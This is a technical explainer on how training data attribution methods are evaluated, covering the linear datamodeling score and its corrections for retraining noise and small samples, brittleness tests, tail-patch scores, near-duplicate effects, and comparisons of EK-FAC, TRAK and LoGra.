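Anyone who has enough compute to retrain a small model many times can compare influence scores directly with the retrained models, without using EK-FAC as a reference. *TRAK* introduced the standard measure for this comparison, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A datamodel is a function that predicts a model's output from the list of its training examples. A linear datamodel gives each example a fixed number and adds up the numbers of the examples on the list. The LDS uses influence scores as these numbers and measures how well the sums predict the outputs of retrained models.

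### The procedure

1. Compute the influence score of every training example on every query, using the method under test.
2. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, usually half of the data.
3. Train R models on each subset with different random seeds, and average their outputs on each query. The output can be the log-probability of the response or any other number that rises when the response becomes more likely.
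4. For each query and subset, add up the influence scores of the examples in the subset. The sum is the predicted output.
5. For each query, compute the Spearman correlation between the M predicted outputs and the M averaged real outputs.
6. Average the correlations over all queries.

The Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a subset's two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation equals

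1 − 6 Σd² / [M(M² − 1)]

Only the order of the sums matters, so the predictions don't need to be in the same units as the outputs.

*TRAK* puts the number of retrained models needed at 100 to 500, because the average over many queries stabilizes quickly. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on scalable attribution, uses 100 subsets, each containing half the data. The same retrained models can be used to test other methods without further training. Li, Le and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, testing 128 groups of parameters in an image generator separately. They found that gradients from some layers predicted the results of retraining far better than gradients from others.

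### An example with six training examples

Suppose a method gives six training examples the scores 4, 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for one query. A developer draws four subsets of three examples each, retrains on them, and records the average probability that the retrained models assign to the response.

| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
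| 1, 2, 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 4, 5, 6 | −3 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

The method ranks the two middle subsets in the wrong order, so Σd² is 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four subsets have only 24 possible orders, and four of those give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a method that assigned scores at random would do at least this well one time in six.

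A Spearman correlation from a small sample also tends to be too close to zero. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a correction in 1948, which uses a second measure of agreement, Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Here five of the six pairs agree, so tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3. The corrected value is

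[(M + 1) · Spearman − 3 · tau] / (M − 2) = (5 · 0.8 − 3 · 2/3) / 2 = 1.0

The correction therefore gives a perfect score to a method that made a mistake. It is right on average over many draws of subsets, but it does not remove the chance error in a single draw. With four subsets and one query, the corrected value can only be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and random scores would reach 1.0 in 5 of the 24 possible orders. One query and four subsets therefore provide almost no evidence about a method, with or without the correction.

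### Noise in the retrained models

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) treats a measured LDS as an estimate of the value that unlimited retraining would give. It identifies three sources of error in the estimate: noise in the retrained models, noise in the attribution method, and too few subsets.

Averaging over R models reduces the noise from retraining without removing it. Let λ be the variance of the output between seeds, divided by the variance between subsets that would remain if each subset's output were averaged over unlimited seeds. The noise has no connection with the predictions, so it adds to the spread of the outputs without adding to the match, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks:

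measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

This shrinkage is called attenuation, and using more subsets doesn't reduce it. Vary and colleagues measured λ by training 28,000 models, each on a random half of its dataset, and have made the models' recorded outputs public. The last three rows of the table show the formula's results for a method with a true correlation of 0.50.

| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
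|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classifying images | Judging whether a sentence answers a question | Predicting Wikipedia text |
| Model | ResNet-9, trained from scratch | BERT, fine-tuned | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned |
| Subsets × seeds | 300 × 40 | 400 × 20 | 400 × 20 |
| Queries | 2,000 | 2,000 | 481 |
| Median λ | 3.43 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Measured value, 1 seed | 0.238 | 0.458 | 0.424 |
| Measured value, 5 seeds | 0.385 | 0.491 | 0.482 |
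| Measured value, 20 seeds | 0.462 | 0.498 | 0.495 |

On CIFAR-10, the model's output depends more on the seed than on which half of the images it is trained on. With the usual five seeds, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only 0.77. The two language models are much less noisy, probably because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained parameters. If so, tests that train a language model from scratch would need more seeds than tests on these two models.

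For any one query, attenuation reduces every method's correlation by the same factor, so it rarely changes which method scores highest on a given set of retrained models. But it distorts comparisons between papers, so a method with a correlation of 0.385 on CIFAR-10 could be as accurate as one with 0.482 on WikiText-2.

The remedy is to estimate the noise and subtract it:

1. For each subset, compute the variance of the output between its R models, then average these variances over the subsets.
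2. Compute the variance, across subsets, of the averaged outputs.
3. Subtract the first variance, divided by R, from the second. What remains is an estimate of the variance that the choice of data caused.
4. Compute the correlation with this smaller variance in the denominator.

In the CIFAR-10 example, set the variance caused by the data to 1. The variance between seeds is then 3.43, and averages of five models have a variance across subsets of 1 + 3.43/5 = 1.686. Subtracting the seed noise of 0.686 recovers the data variance of 1, and multiplying 0.385 by √1.686 recovers 0.50. Estimating the noise requires at least two seeds per subset, so a developer with only one can't make the correction.

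Without the correction, a developer with a fixed number of training runs has to choose between more seeds, which reduce attenuation, and more subsets, which reduce random error. According to the error bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs without the correction and four times as many with it. In their experiments, two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the ordinary five-seed LDS with 2 to 5 times fewer retrained models. The ordinary LDS still includes attenuation, so using fewer models this way mainly helps people who want scores comparable with those in older papers.

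The method has some weak points. The formulas are for Pearson correlations, and converting the result to a Spearman correlation assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. The WikiText-2 outputs are not normally distributed, and they deviate further as more seeds are averaged, but the resulting error was at most about 0.006 in 220 tested settings. The proofs also assume independent seeds, whereas the WikiText-2 models share seeds across subsets. For very noisy queries, the experiments cap the correction, so some attenuation can remain when λ/R exceeds 3.

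### Noise in the attribution method

Influence scores are also partly random because they depend on which trained model supplies the gradients, on the random projection in TRAK, and on the random sampling that EK-FAC uses to estimate curvature. Researchers often reduce this noise by ensembling, which means averaging the scores from several independently trained models. The same formula applies, with the number of models in the ensemble, E, in place of R and the attribution method's noise ratio, c, in place of λ. If c were 3, scores from one model would reach half the correlation of an infinitely large ensemble, and averaged scores from ten models would reach 88% of it.

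Vary and colleagues use the formula to forecast a large ensemble's LDS without computing the ensemble. Forecasts from two ensemble members came within 0.008 of the measured LDS on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, and within 0.005 on WikiText-2. The exception was TRAK with a single model per member on CIFAR-10, where the scores varied so much that the forecast required five members.

This noise in the scores should be treated differently from the noise in the retrained models. Removing the retraining noise gives a fairer picture of the method, because that noise comes from the measurement. But a user who computes influence from one model will still have noise in the scores, so the LDS of a large ensemble, measured or forecast, overstates the LDS that user will get. Most people who want to explain an output of a released language model have only one model.

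### Too few subsets

The third error is the tendency towards zero in the six-example case. On average, the ordinary Spearman correlation differs from its true value by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where M is the number of subsets and τ and ρ are the true Kendall and Spearman correlations. For bell-curve data with ρ = 0.483, τ is 0.333, so the average measured value would be about 0.393 with four subsets and 0.478 with 100.

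A bias of 0.005 is negligible for one query, whose correlation can easily be off by 0.1 by chance. But an LDS averages over hundreds or thousands of queries, which reduces the chance errors and leaves the bias unchanged. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Vary and colleagues, bias was the larger part of the error. With Hoeffding's correction, TRAK's LDS from 32 subsets was as accurate as its LDS from 96 subsets without the correction, judged against the value from all 300 subsets.

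In the same test, using four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the reference value. This doesn't contradict the case with six training examples, because the test averaged over 2,000 queries and used 40 retrained models per subset, or 160 models in all. The reference value came from the same models, so the 3.2% leaves out the error from retraining noise. A few subsets can measure a method's average accuracy, but not whether its scores for one particular query are right.

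### Why half the data

Using half-size subsets keeps the noise manageable. If effects add up, the variance between subsets is proportional to α(1 − α), where α is the share of the data in each subset, so it is largest when α is one half. With subsets of 99% it is 25 times smaller, and if the noise between seeds stayed the same, λ for WikiText-2 would rise from 0.39 to about 10. A true correlation of 0.50 would then be measured as 0.29 with five seeds.

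The disadvantage is that removing half the data is a drastic change, while influence functions extrapolate from a tiny change in weight. Even MAGIC's predictions weaken as the removed share approaches 20%. A low LDS may therefore mean that a method's scores are bad, or that good scores don't extrapolate that far. Ilyas and Engstrom avoided this problem by fixing the seed, which let them remove as little as 1% of the data.

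Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, show how much these sizes affect the scores. Their method avoids the Hessian by randomly perturbing the trained parameters and measuring whether the losses on a training example and a query rise and fall together. They compared it with EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity on CIFAR-10, varying the size of the subsets and of the pool they came from. Every method scored higher when the pool was smaller. Their own method scored slightly higher than EK-FAC with small datasets and slightly lower with large ones, so a test at only one setting could have put either method ahead, though the difference with large datasets was within the margin of error.

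### The assumption that effects add up

Step 4 adds up scores, which assumes that the effect of a group of examples equals the sum of their separate effects. *TRAK* defends using this assumption in the LDS on the grounds that nearly all attribution methods already make it. Influence functions make it implicitly, because they extrapolate linearly from the training examples' current weights.

*Datamodels* (2022), on which the LDS builds, fits one number per training example directly to the outputs of retrained models instead of computing influence scores. On CIFAR-10, sums of these numbers almost perfectly predicted the average output of 100 models trained on an unseen subset. This shows that additive scores with a very high LDS exist for that dataset, though fitting them took up to 300,000 trained models in *TRAK*'s comparison.

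Duplicated data can lower the LDS even when a method's leave-one-out estimates are correct. Suppose a response depends entirely on one news story, and the training data holds k copies of it. The response appears if at least one copy is in the subset. With random halves of a large dataset, the best additive scores can explain only a share k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance in the output. This share is two thirds for two copies and 5/31 for five, which caps the correlation at 0.82 and 0.40 respectively. When there are two or more copies, each one's leave-one-out effect is zero, so a method that estimated these effects perfectly would predict none of the variation in the output.

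*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the LDS is undefined even though every score is exact. A model succeeds only if its training data includes group 1 or group 2, together with group 3 or group 4. A common score for each group is its Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders in which the groups could be added. By symmetry, every group's Shapley value is 1/4. The predicted result for any two groups is therefore 1/2, the sum of their scores, but four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. Since the predictions are all equal, their correlation with the actual results is undefined.

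To test whether such interactions occur in trained models, Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on subsets of eight data groups. The task was to carry out chains of three arithmetic steps, and the groups taught different steps, with some overlap. The team fitted several datamodels to the results, then used each one to predict outputs for unseen subsets, both directly and by adding up the Shapley values derived from it. One flexible datamodel had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the real outputs when it predicted directly, but only 0.39 when reduced to a sum of individual scores, a loss due entirely to the summing that the LDS requires.

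They designed this task to contain strong interactions, so we can't tell from it how common such losses are. In another experiment, they trained a model on eight groups of arithmetic problems with worked solutions, using all 256 combinations of groups. Effects that no additive scores could capture made up as much as 66% of the variance partway through training, and about 22% at the end. Even with that 22% missing, perfect additive scores could still reach a correlation of 0.88. In a more conventional setting, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on documents linking sports with music. An additive datamodel explained 58% of the variance on unseen subsets, and one that allowed interactions explained 67%.

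Additivity seems a fair approximation for individual images but a riskier one for duplicated text or facts that work only in combination, both of which are common in language-model training data. If the LDS is low on such data, a developer can't tell from it whether the scores are wrong or whether no list of individual scores could do better. When there are only a handful of data groups, the developer can find out by retraining on every combination, fitting the best additive scores, and using their correlation as the ceiling for the LDS. Estimating that ceiling for thousands of separate examples takes far more models than estimating the LDS itself.

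### What an average over the whole ranking leaves out

People who use attribution to explain an output usually read only the first ten or so training examples, but the LDS depends on every training example. When subsets are random halves, each example contributes to the variance of the predicted sums in proportion to the square of its score. Suppose ten examples have a score of 10, and 10,000 others have scores of 1 or −1 in equal numbers. The top ten contribute 1,000 out of 11,000, or 9% of the variance. A second method that gave those ten a score of zero would miss every example the user wants to see, yet its sums would have a correlation of 0.95 with the first method's, and the two methods would have nearly the same LDS.

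The effect depends on how the scores are distributed. Grosse and colleagues observed heavy tails, which suggests that a few examples sometimes dominate. When they do, mistakes at the top of the ranking have a larger effect. Users can't tell from the LDS alone whether a few examples dominate, so those who care about the top of the ranking need a test that removes the top-ranked examples and retrains.

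Because the LDS uses ranks, it also doesn't measure the size of effects. A method that overstates every effect tenfold has the same LDS as one that gets the sizes right. This is harmless for ranking training examples, but it matters when paying contributors according to how much their data changed the model.

The final average over queries hides differences between them. An LDS of 0.4 could mean a method does moderately well on every query, or that it does very well on half of them and fails on the rest. Showing the distribution over queries takes no extra retraining.

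### The cost of retraining

The LDS requires so much retraining that it is limited to small models or short training runs. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that such tests typically need hundreds or thousands of retrained models, which is too much computation for a developer who only wants to choose a good damping value. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces how image generators learn concepts, estimates that training one barely adequate text-to-image model takes about 8 days on a graphics card. At that rate, the 64 models of a modest LDS test would take more than 500 days. The paper also objects that a concept such as eyeglasses can appear in more than half of the images, so many examples remain after random removal. The effect of removing them may appear suddenly once enough are gone, and additive scores can't represent such a jump.

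Whether retraining is feasible depends more on the amount of training than on the size of the model. Heidari and colleagues could fine-tune Qwen2-7B 96 times because each run used at most 120 documents. Kreer and colleagues considered retraining prohibitive for the Pythia family of language models, so they compared only the methods' computing requirements there. The test isn't feasible for the pretraining of a large language model, so *LoRIF* proposes replacing it there with the tail-patch score, which measures the effect of one extra training step on the top-ranked examples.

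Developers therefore usually measure the LDS on a small model such as GPT-2, then apply the method to a model dozens or hundreds of times larger. The score is evidence of how well the method works on the larger model only to the extent that the method's errors are similar at both scales. That is doubtful for a method like LoGra, which compresses the larger model's gradients much more if the projected size stays the same.

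### What to report with a score

For EK-FAC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, Vary and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.464, but Quirke and colleagues measured 0.257. Vary and colleagues averaged the influence scores of ten models and fine-tuned with batches of 8 examples, while Quirke and colleagues used batches of 64. Because the setups differed, the gap doesn't necessarily mean that either team made a mistake.

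An LDS should therefore be reported with its settings. The sizes of the subsets and of the pool they came from show how drastic a change the scores had to predict. Readers can estimate the bias and the attenuation from the number of subsets and the number of seeds per subset, provided the paper also gives λ and states whether the LDS has already been corrected for either. The ensemble size shows whether a user with a single model can expect the same accuracy.

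Damping belongs on the list because it changes the scores. Vary and colleagues used a fixed value of 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC, while Grosse and colleagues and Choe and colleagues set it to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue in each layer. An LDS measured with one setting is not evidence for scores computed with the other. If a developer tried several damping values and kept the one with the highest LDS, the reported LDS should come from queries and subsets that were not used to choose it.

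The LDS also depends on which model output is measured. For the QNLI test, *TRAK* removed a BERT layer that squeezes large values together, and states that this raised the LDS.

Error bars also need an explanation, since they can include different sources of variation. Quirke and colleagues resampled their 400 retrained models, which accounts for variation from the choice of subsets and from retraining, but not for noise in the attribution method. Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment five times with new seeds, including the computation of the scores, so their error bars also include that noise. Using many queries doesn't replace either approach, because all the queries share the same retrained models, and one unusual training run affects many of them at once.

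A sufficient report of the EK-FAC result on WikiText-2 would include the Spearman LDS of 0.464, not corrected for noise, and the details of how it was measured. There were 400 subsets, each containing half of the 4,656 passages, and the same five seeds were used for every subset. The median λ was 0.39. Scores were averaged over ten models, with damping of 10⁻⁸, and the output was the negative loss on 481 validation documents.

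## Testing the highest-ranked examples directly

A method can have a good LDS and still leave the ten most influential examples out of its top ten, which are often the only examples a user reads.

Selection also makes the top of the list less accurate than the rest, because examples with large positive errors are more likely to rank there. If effects add up and there is no retraining noise, the Pearson version of the LDS equals the correlation between influence scores and true effects across all training examples. If this correlation is 0.5 for a million examples, and scores and effects are jointly normal, the first-ranked example has a score about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, but its expected true effect is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. About 7,500 examples have effects larger than that. Real influence scores have heavy tails. If true effects cause these tails,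 the important examples are easier to find than in this calculation, but if errors cause them, the top of the list is even less reliable.

The top examples' share of the total influence also varies by dataset. *STRIDE* (2026) estimated influence for models fine-tuned on several datasets. By its scores, the top 10% of examples accounted for 90% of the influence in Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, but only 18% in SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. On data like SafeRLHF, removing the top ten examples would change little even if the ranking were perfect.

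### The brittleness test

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of real changes to the data. The brittleness test makes such a change by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. It comes from *Datamodels*, which looked for small sets of training images without which a model would misclassify a given test image. For image classifiers, Choe and colleagues ran it as follows:

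1. Train five models on the full data with different seeds, and choose 100 test images that all five classify correctly.
2. For one test image, rank the training images by influence and remove the k highest.
3. Retrain three models with different seeds, and check whether they misclassify the test image on average.
4. Repeat this for other values of k and for the other test images.
5. For each k, report the share of the 100 test images that the retrained models get wrong after the removal of at most k training images.

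This share rises faster with k when the method is better at finding important examples. A language model has no single correct class, so for GPT-2 the team removed the top-ranked passages for each of 50 test sequences, retrained, and reported the mean perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a rise from 20 to 22 means that this loss went up by about 0.1. One unusual sequence can dominate the mean. If its perplexity goes from 200 to 300, the mean over 50 sequences rises by 2 even if the other 49 stay the same, so the change in loss for each sequence is worth reporting too.

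The test removes many examples because retraining noise usually hides the effect of removing just one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) retrained a small network on data about concrete, leaving out one example at a time. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was near zero, and real differences appeared only in averages over a very large number of runs.

The removed examples differ by query and method, so retrained models can't be shared between queries or methods as they can with the LDS. With 100 test images, three seeds and six values of k, testing one method takes 1,800 training runs. Choe and colleagues chose benchmarks on which up to 1,800 runs were feasible. They found LoGra slightly less accurate than EK-FAC.

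Instead of fixing k, one can also search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal changes a prediction. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) did this with influence functions and often found small sets for simple text classifiers. A small set suggests that the prediction is fragile. Mislabelling examples is a different test from removing them, because wrong labels add false evidence. In *Datamodels*, mislabelling 35 chosen training images was enough to flip the prediction for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, while predictions were less sensitive to removal.

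### Two control removals

Some predictions change after retraining no matter which examples are removed. Suppose that models trained on the full data classify a certain image correctly with 90% of seeds. The image has a 59% chance of passing the selection in step 1. Even if a removal has no effect, at least two of three retrained models will misclassify the image 2.8% of the time. With six values of k, the chance that this happens at least once is about 16%. Because step 5 counts removals of "at most k", a chance result at one k also counts at every larger k.

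A brittleness test therefore needs a control that removes k random examples. This control takes few training runs, because the same randomly reduced datasets can be used for every query. For a classifier, it also helps to draw random examples from the query's own class, because removing many cat images makes any cat harder to recognise.

However, beating random removal is easy. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran a brittleness test on a small image classifier using influence scores from untrained networks, and every method still beat random removal. An untrained network has learned nothing from the data, so its gradients probably reflect little more than resemblance between the images and between their labels.

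For this reason, a second control should remove the k examples most similar to the query, as ranked by BM25 or representation similarity. If this changes the output as much as removing the top-ranked examples does, the influence scores were no better than a similarity search at identifying important examples. The results should include the overlap between the two lists, because if they share eight of ten examples, the comparison depends on the remaining two. For language models, the removed sets should also match in total length, because ten long documents contain more training signal than ten sentences.

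### The tail-patch score

Nobody can repeat the pretraining of a large language model for each query. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, instead measured how the model changes when it trains on a retrieved example once more. They tested TrackStar, their own attribution method, which scales projected gradients to unit length and reduces the weight of directions that many queries share. The model had 8 billion parameters, and the 5,415 queries were factual prompts, such as one about the country where Carleton College is located. The procedure has four steps:

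1. Retrieve the ten highest-ranked training examples for a query.
2. Starting from the final model, take one training step on a single retrieved example, with the settings used in pretraining.
3. Measure the change in the probability of the target answer.
4. Return to the final model and repeat for the other examples, then average over examples and queries.

The test takes 54,150 steps for one method, each on a single text. Pretraining took 187,000 steps on 1,024 sequences each, so the test processes about 0.03% as many sequences.

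With Wikipedia sentences as candidates, the first-ranked example raised the probability of the answer by 1.90 percentage points on average, and the top ten by 0.90. Chang and colleagues' averages for different k imply about 1.15 points for each of the second and third examples and 0.62 for each of the sixth to tenth, so TrackStar's order was informative even within the top ten. The score also depends on the query, so two methods are comparable only on the same queries. The score was 0.69 points for facts the model already got right and 1.42 for facts it got wrong, where the probability had more room to rise.

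Later papers changed the procedure. Li and colleagues put all k examples into one batch, take a single step and measure the change in log-probability. *STRIDE* includes a control in its score by subtracting the change that random examples produce. *LoRIF* points out that the original training settings are infeasible for models trained with very large batches on thousands of graphics cards. Testers must then choose other settings, which can affect the result.

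The gradient dot product should do better than methods that use the Hessian on a single tail-patch step, as it should in the first steps of further training. But when Chang and colleagues searched the whole pretraining corpus, examples retrieved by dot product raised the probability by 0.04 points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar. Without normalisation, the dot product often retrieved long, irrelevant texts. They found this somewhat surprising and concluded that the normalisation and Hessian corrections remove noise.

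*LoRIF* provides some evidence that tail-patch scores agree with retraining. Except for representation similarity, methods with a higher LDS also had higher tail-patch scores, and the relationship was nearly linear. *LoRIF* concludes that the tail-patch score can replace the LDS on frontier models, but this assumes that the pattern continues in models too large for anyone to measure the LDS.

Like the PBRF, the tail-patch score can miss an example that mattered early in training. Chang and colleagues suspect that models learn very common facts early and that the relevant texts then have only small gradients. Testing examples one at a time also misses interactions. If one text places a person in Amsterdam and another places Amsterdam in the Netherlands, the model may need both texts to name the person's country, and an extra training step on either one alone may do little.

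A high tail-patch score also doesn't show that the model learned the answer from that example. A new sentence that states the answer would probably raise the answer's probability too, even though it was never in the training data. The tail-patch score measures the effect of training the finished model further on an example, whereas the brittleness test measures the effect of leaving the example out when training a new model.

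### Near-copies in the training data

The two tests disagree most clearly when an influential example has many near-copies. Suppose the training data holds 50 copies of a news story, so that removing one has almost no effect. A tail-patch step trains the model on the story alone. In Chang and colleagues' pretraining, the story would have been one of 1,024 texts in its batch, so with plain gradient descent and the same learning rate, the extra step changes the model about as much as 1,024 ordinary exposures. This step can therefore raise the probability of the response considerably, unless that probability is already close to 1.

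*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how near-copies affect influence by comparing the self-influence of unique records with that of records that had near-copies in the training data. A record's self-influence is the effect of its presence in the training data on the model's performance on that record.

| | Unique records | Records with near-copies |
|---|---|---|
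| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap between the model's text and the record (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |

The model reproduced the records with near-copies about five times as well as those without, even though each had about a third of the self-influence. A text can therefore be important even if removing it has little effect. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes a similar argument against using leave-one-out retraining as a gold standard.

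In a brittleness test, a method that ranks ten of the 50 copies first will appear to fail, because 40 copies remain after those ten are removed. The result would look the same if the method had retrieved ten irrelevant texts. To distinguish the two cases, a tester can remove each top-ranked example along with its near-copies, then compare the effect with that of removing the same number of other texts. If the output still doesn't change, either the model didn't rely on the story or other texts contain the same information in different words.

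Tail-patch scores have the opposite problem. Ten copies of one useful text each receive a high score, so a list of copies can outscore a list of ten different causes. Putting the examples in one batch doesn't help, because the average gradient of ten identical texts equals the gradient of one. Such repetitive lists are common. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work which found that the most influential examples often form clusters. That work added a measure of diversity when selecting examples, but this can favour outliers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses token-level scores to explain why redundant and distracting text makes attribution less accurate, and ranks each document by its highest-scoring tokens.

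### A study that used both tests

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested a new method, DABGO, with tail-patch scores and with retraining. The influence formula qᵀH⁻¹g gives the same number if the query and the training example are swapped, so DABGO trains on the query and measures how the loss on each training text changes. It makes two copies of the model and takes ten steps that lower the query's loss in one and ten that raise it in the other. A training text's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. This requires no gradients for individual training texts, but it takes two full passes over the training data.

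The team trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of literature from Project Gutenberg. The queries were texts the models had generated. For the tail-patch test, the team took one training step on the top k texts together and measured the absolute change in the query's likelihood, as a percentage of its original value. The baselines were random texts, BM25, TrackStar without its query-specific correction, and Gecko, a model that represents texts as vectors for comparing their meanings.

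| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 5 | Wikipedia, k = 20 | Gutenberg, k = 1 | Gutenberg, k = 5 | Gutenberg, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6 | 4.7 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 95.0 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 55.2 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 177.7 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 258.6 | 470.7 |

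DABGO had the highest score in four of these six columns. The random row shows how much of a score can be noise. On Gutenberg, a step on random passages changed the likelihood by more than 40%, so TrackStar's 50.8 at k = 5 is hardly better than chance. Because the measure ignores the direction of the change, a text that makes the query less likely also counts as influential. The percentages are large partly because they measure changes in the likelihood of whole passages. If a passage of 100 tokens becomes 5.7 times as likely, a change of 470%, its loss per token falls by less than 0.02.

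For the retraining test, Berdoz and colleagues used four methods to rank training texts for each of four Gutenberg queries. They removed the top 20, 50 or 100 texts from each ranking and retrained the model each time, producing 48 models. Each removal took out at most 0.6% of the training set. The average loss on the queries was consistently higher after removing DABGO's texts than after removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. BM25 and Gecko are the similarity controls, so the result suggests that DABGO detected influence that text similarity missed.

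The authors call this strong agreement with the ground truth, but four queries are too few to support that claim. They report no retraining after random removals, and they describe one new model per removal, so retraining noise could account for some of the differences. They also made the data redundant by cutting the texts into blocks of 256 tokens that start every 128 tokens, so nearly every token appears in two blocks. Removing one block leaves all of its words in its neighbours, so a method that ranks neighbouring blocks together has an advantage in the retraining test.

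### Costs and blind spots

A developer with a large model can run the tail-patch test on every query and retrain a smaller model for a few dozen of them. The costs below assume 50 queries.

| Test | Compute | Errors it can reveal | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 500 training runs (100 subsets, five seeds), shared by all queries and methods | Inaccurate scores across the whole ranking | A poor top ten can go unnoticed |
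| Brittleness test | 150 training runs per method for one value of k and three seeds, and 150 more for the similarity control | Top-ranked examples that the output doesn't depend on | Correct examples look unimportant if copies remain |
| Brittleness test with near-copies grouped | The same, plus a search for near-copies | The same, with fewer false alarms | Paraphrases may escape the search |
| Tail-patch score | 500 single training steps per method for the top ten, with no retraining | Top-ranked examples that don't move the model towards the output | Texts the model never learned from can score well, and early influences can score badly |

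## How close fast estimates have come to costlier ones

On GPT-2, a projection method can match EK-FAC's LDS if it stores one-sixteenth of the entries of every training gradient. If it stores about one entry in a thousand, its LDS drops to about a third of EK-FAC's. Most published runs on models with billions of parameters stored an even smaller share, and none of the studies below measured how close their scores came to EK-FAC's on models that large.

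### Early comparisons: EK-FAC and LoGra

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were vision transformers with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues wanted to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, so they first checked how much accuracy they would lose by using EK-FAC. They compared its estimates, and those of LiSSA, an older iterative solver, with the PBRF. EK-FAC came about as close to the PBRF as LiSSA did, and it computed the inverse Hessian product orders of magnitude faster.

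This result supports replacing LiSSA with EK-FAC, but LiSSA is also an approximation, so matching it is only a modest test of accuracy. Grosse and colleagues also did not settle how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they cared about. They expected their scores to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations.

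In 2024, Choe and colleagues compared LoGra with EK-FAC and three other methods on three small benchmarks: a simple network on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on WikiText. They checked each method against retrained models, using both the LDS and the brittleness test. LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC and clearly above gradient dot products, TRAK and representation similarity. They had no public implementation of TRAK for language models, so the WikiText comparison omits the projection method most similar to LoGra. PCA initialisation beat random initialisation on the two image benchmarks but did poorly on GPT-2.

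Choe and colleagues offer two explanations for LoGra's accuracy. Its projection uses so little memory that LoGra can keep more dimensions than TRAK. It also computes the curvature of the projected gradients directly, whereas EK-FAC assumes a factorised structure. The second explanation suggests that LoGra might become more accurate than EK-FAC with enough dimensions. Later results on GPT-2 support the first explanation much better than the second.

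### How tuning changes the ranking of methods

The result of comparing two methods depends partly on the settings used for each. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) systematically varied these settings for TRAK, LoGra, influence functions with several solvers, and TracIn, which adds up gradient dot products over saved checkpoints. The benchmarks were a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR, and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. Each LDS was computed from 50 retrained models.

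In one test, raising the damping from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² tripled the LDS of influence functions computed by conjugate gradient. Most of the differences that papers report between methods are smaller than that. If a team tunes the damping for its own method but runs a rival method at the default value, any difference in their scores may be due mostly to the tuning.

The best damping also depends on the projection dimension. *TRAK* reported that its LDS sometimes fell when the projection kept more dimensions, although more dimensions should preserve more information. The 2025 experiments showed that damping explains the drop. At 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly with little damping, but with well-chosen damping the larger projection gave a better LDS than a smaller one.

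The formula for damped influence explains why. A larger projection adds directions in which the curvature is close to zero. Suppose one of them has a curvature of 10⁻⁵. With damping of 10⁻⁴, the inverse multiplies gradients along it by 1/(10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴), or about 9,100. With damping of 10⁻², the factor is only about 100. A direction with a curvature of 1 has a factor of about 1 in both cases. So with light damping, small errors in the nearly flat directions can outweigh the rest of the score.

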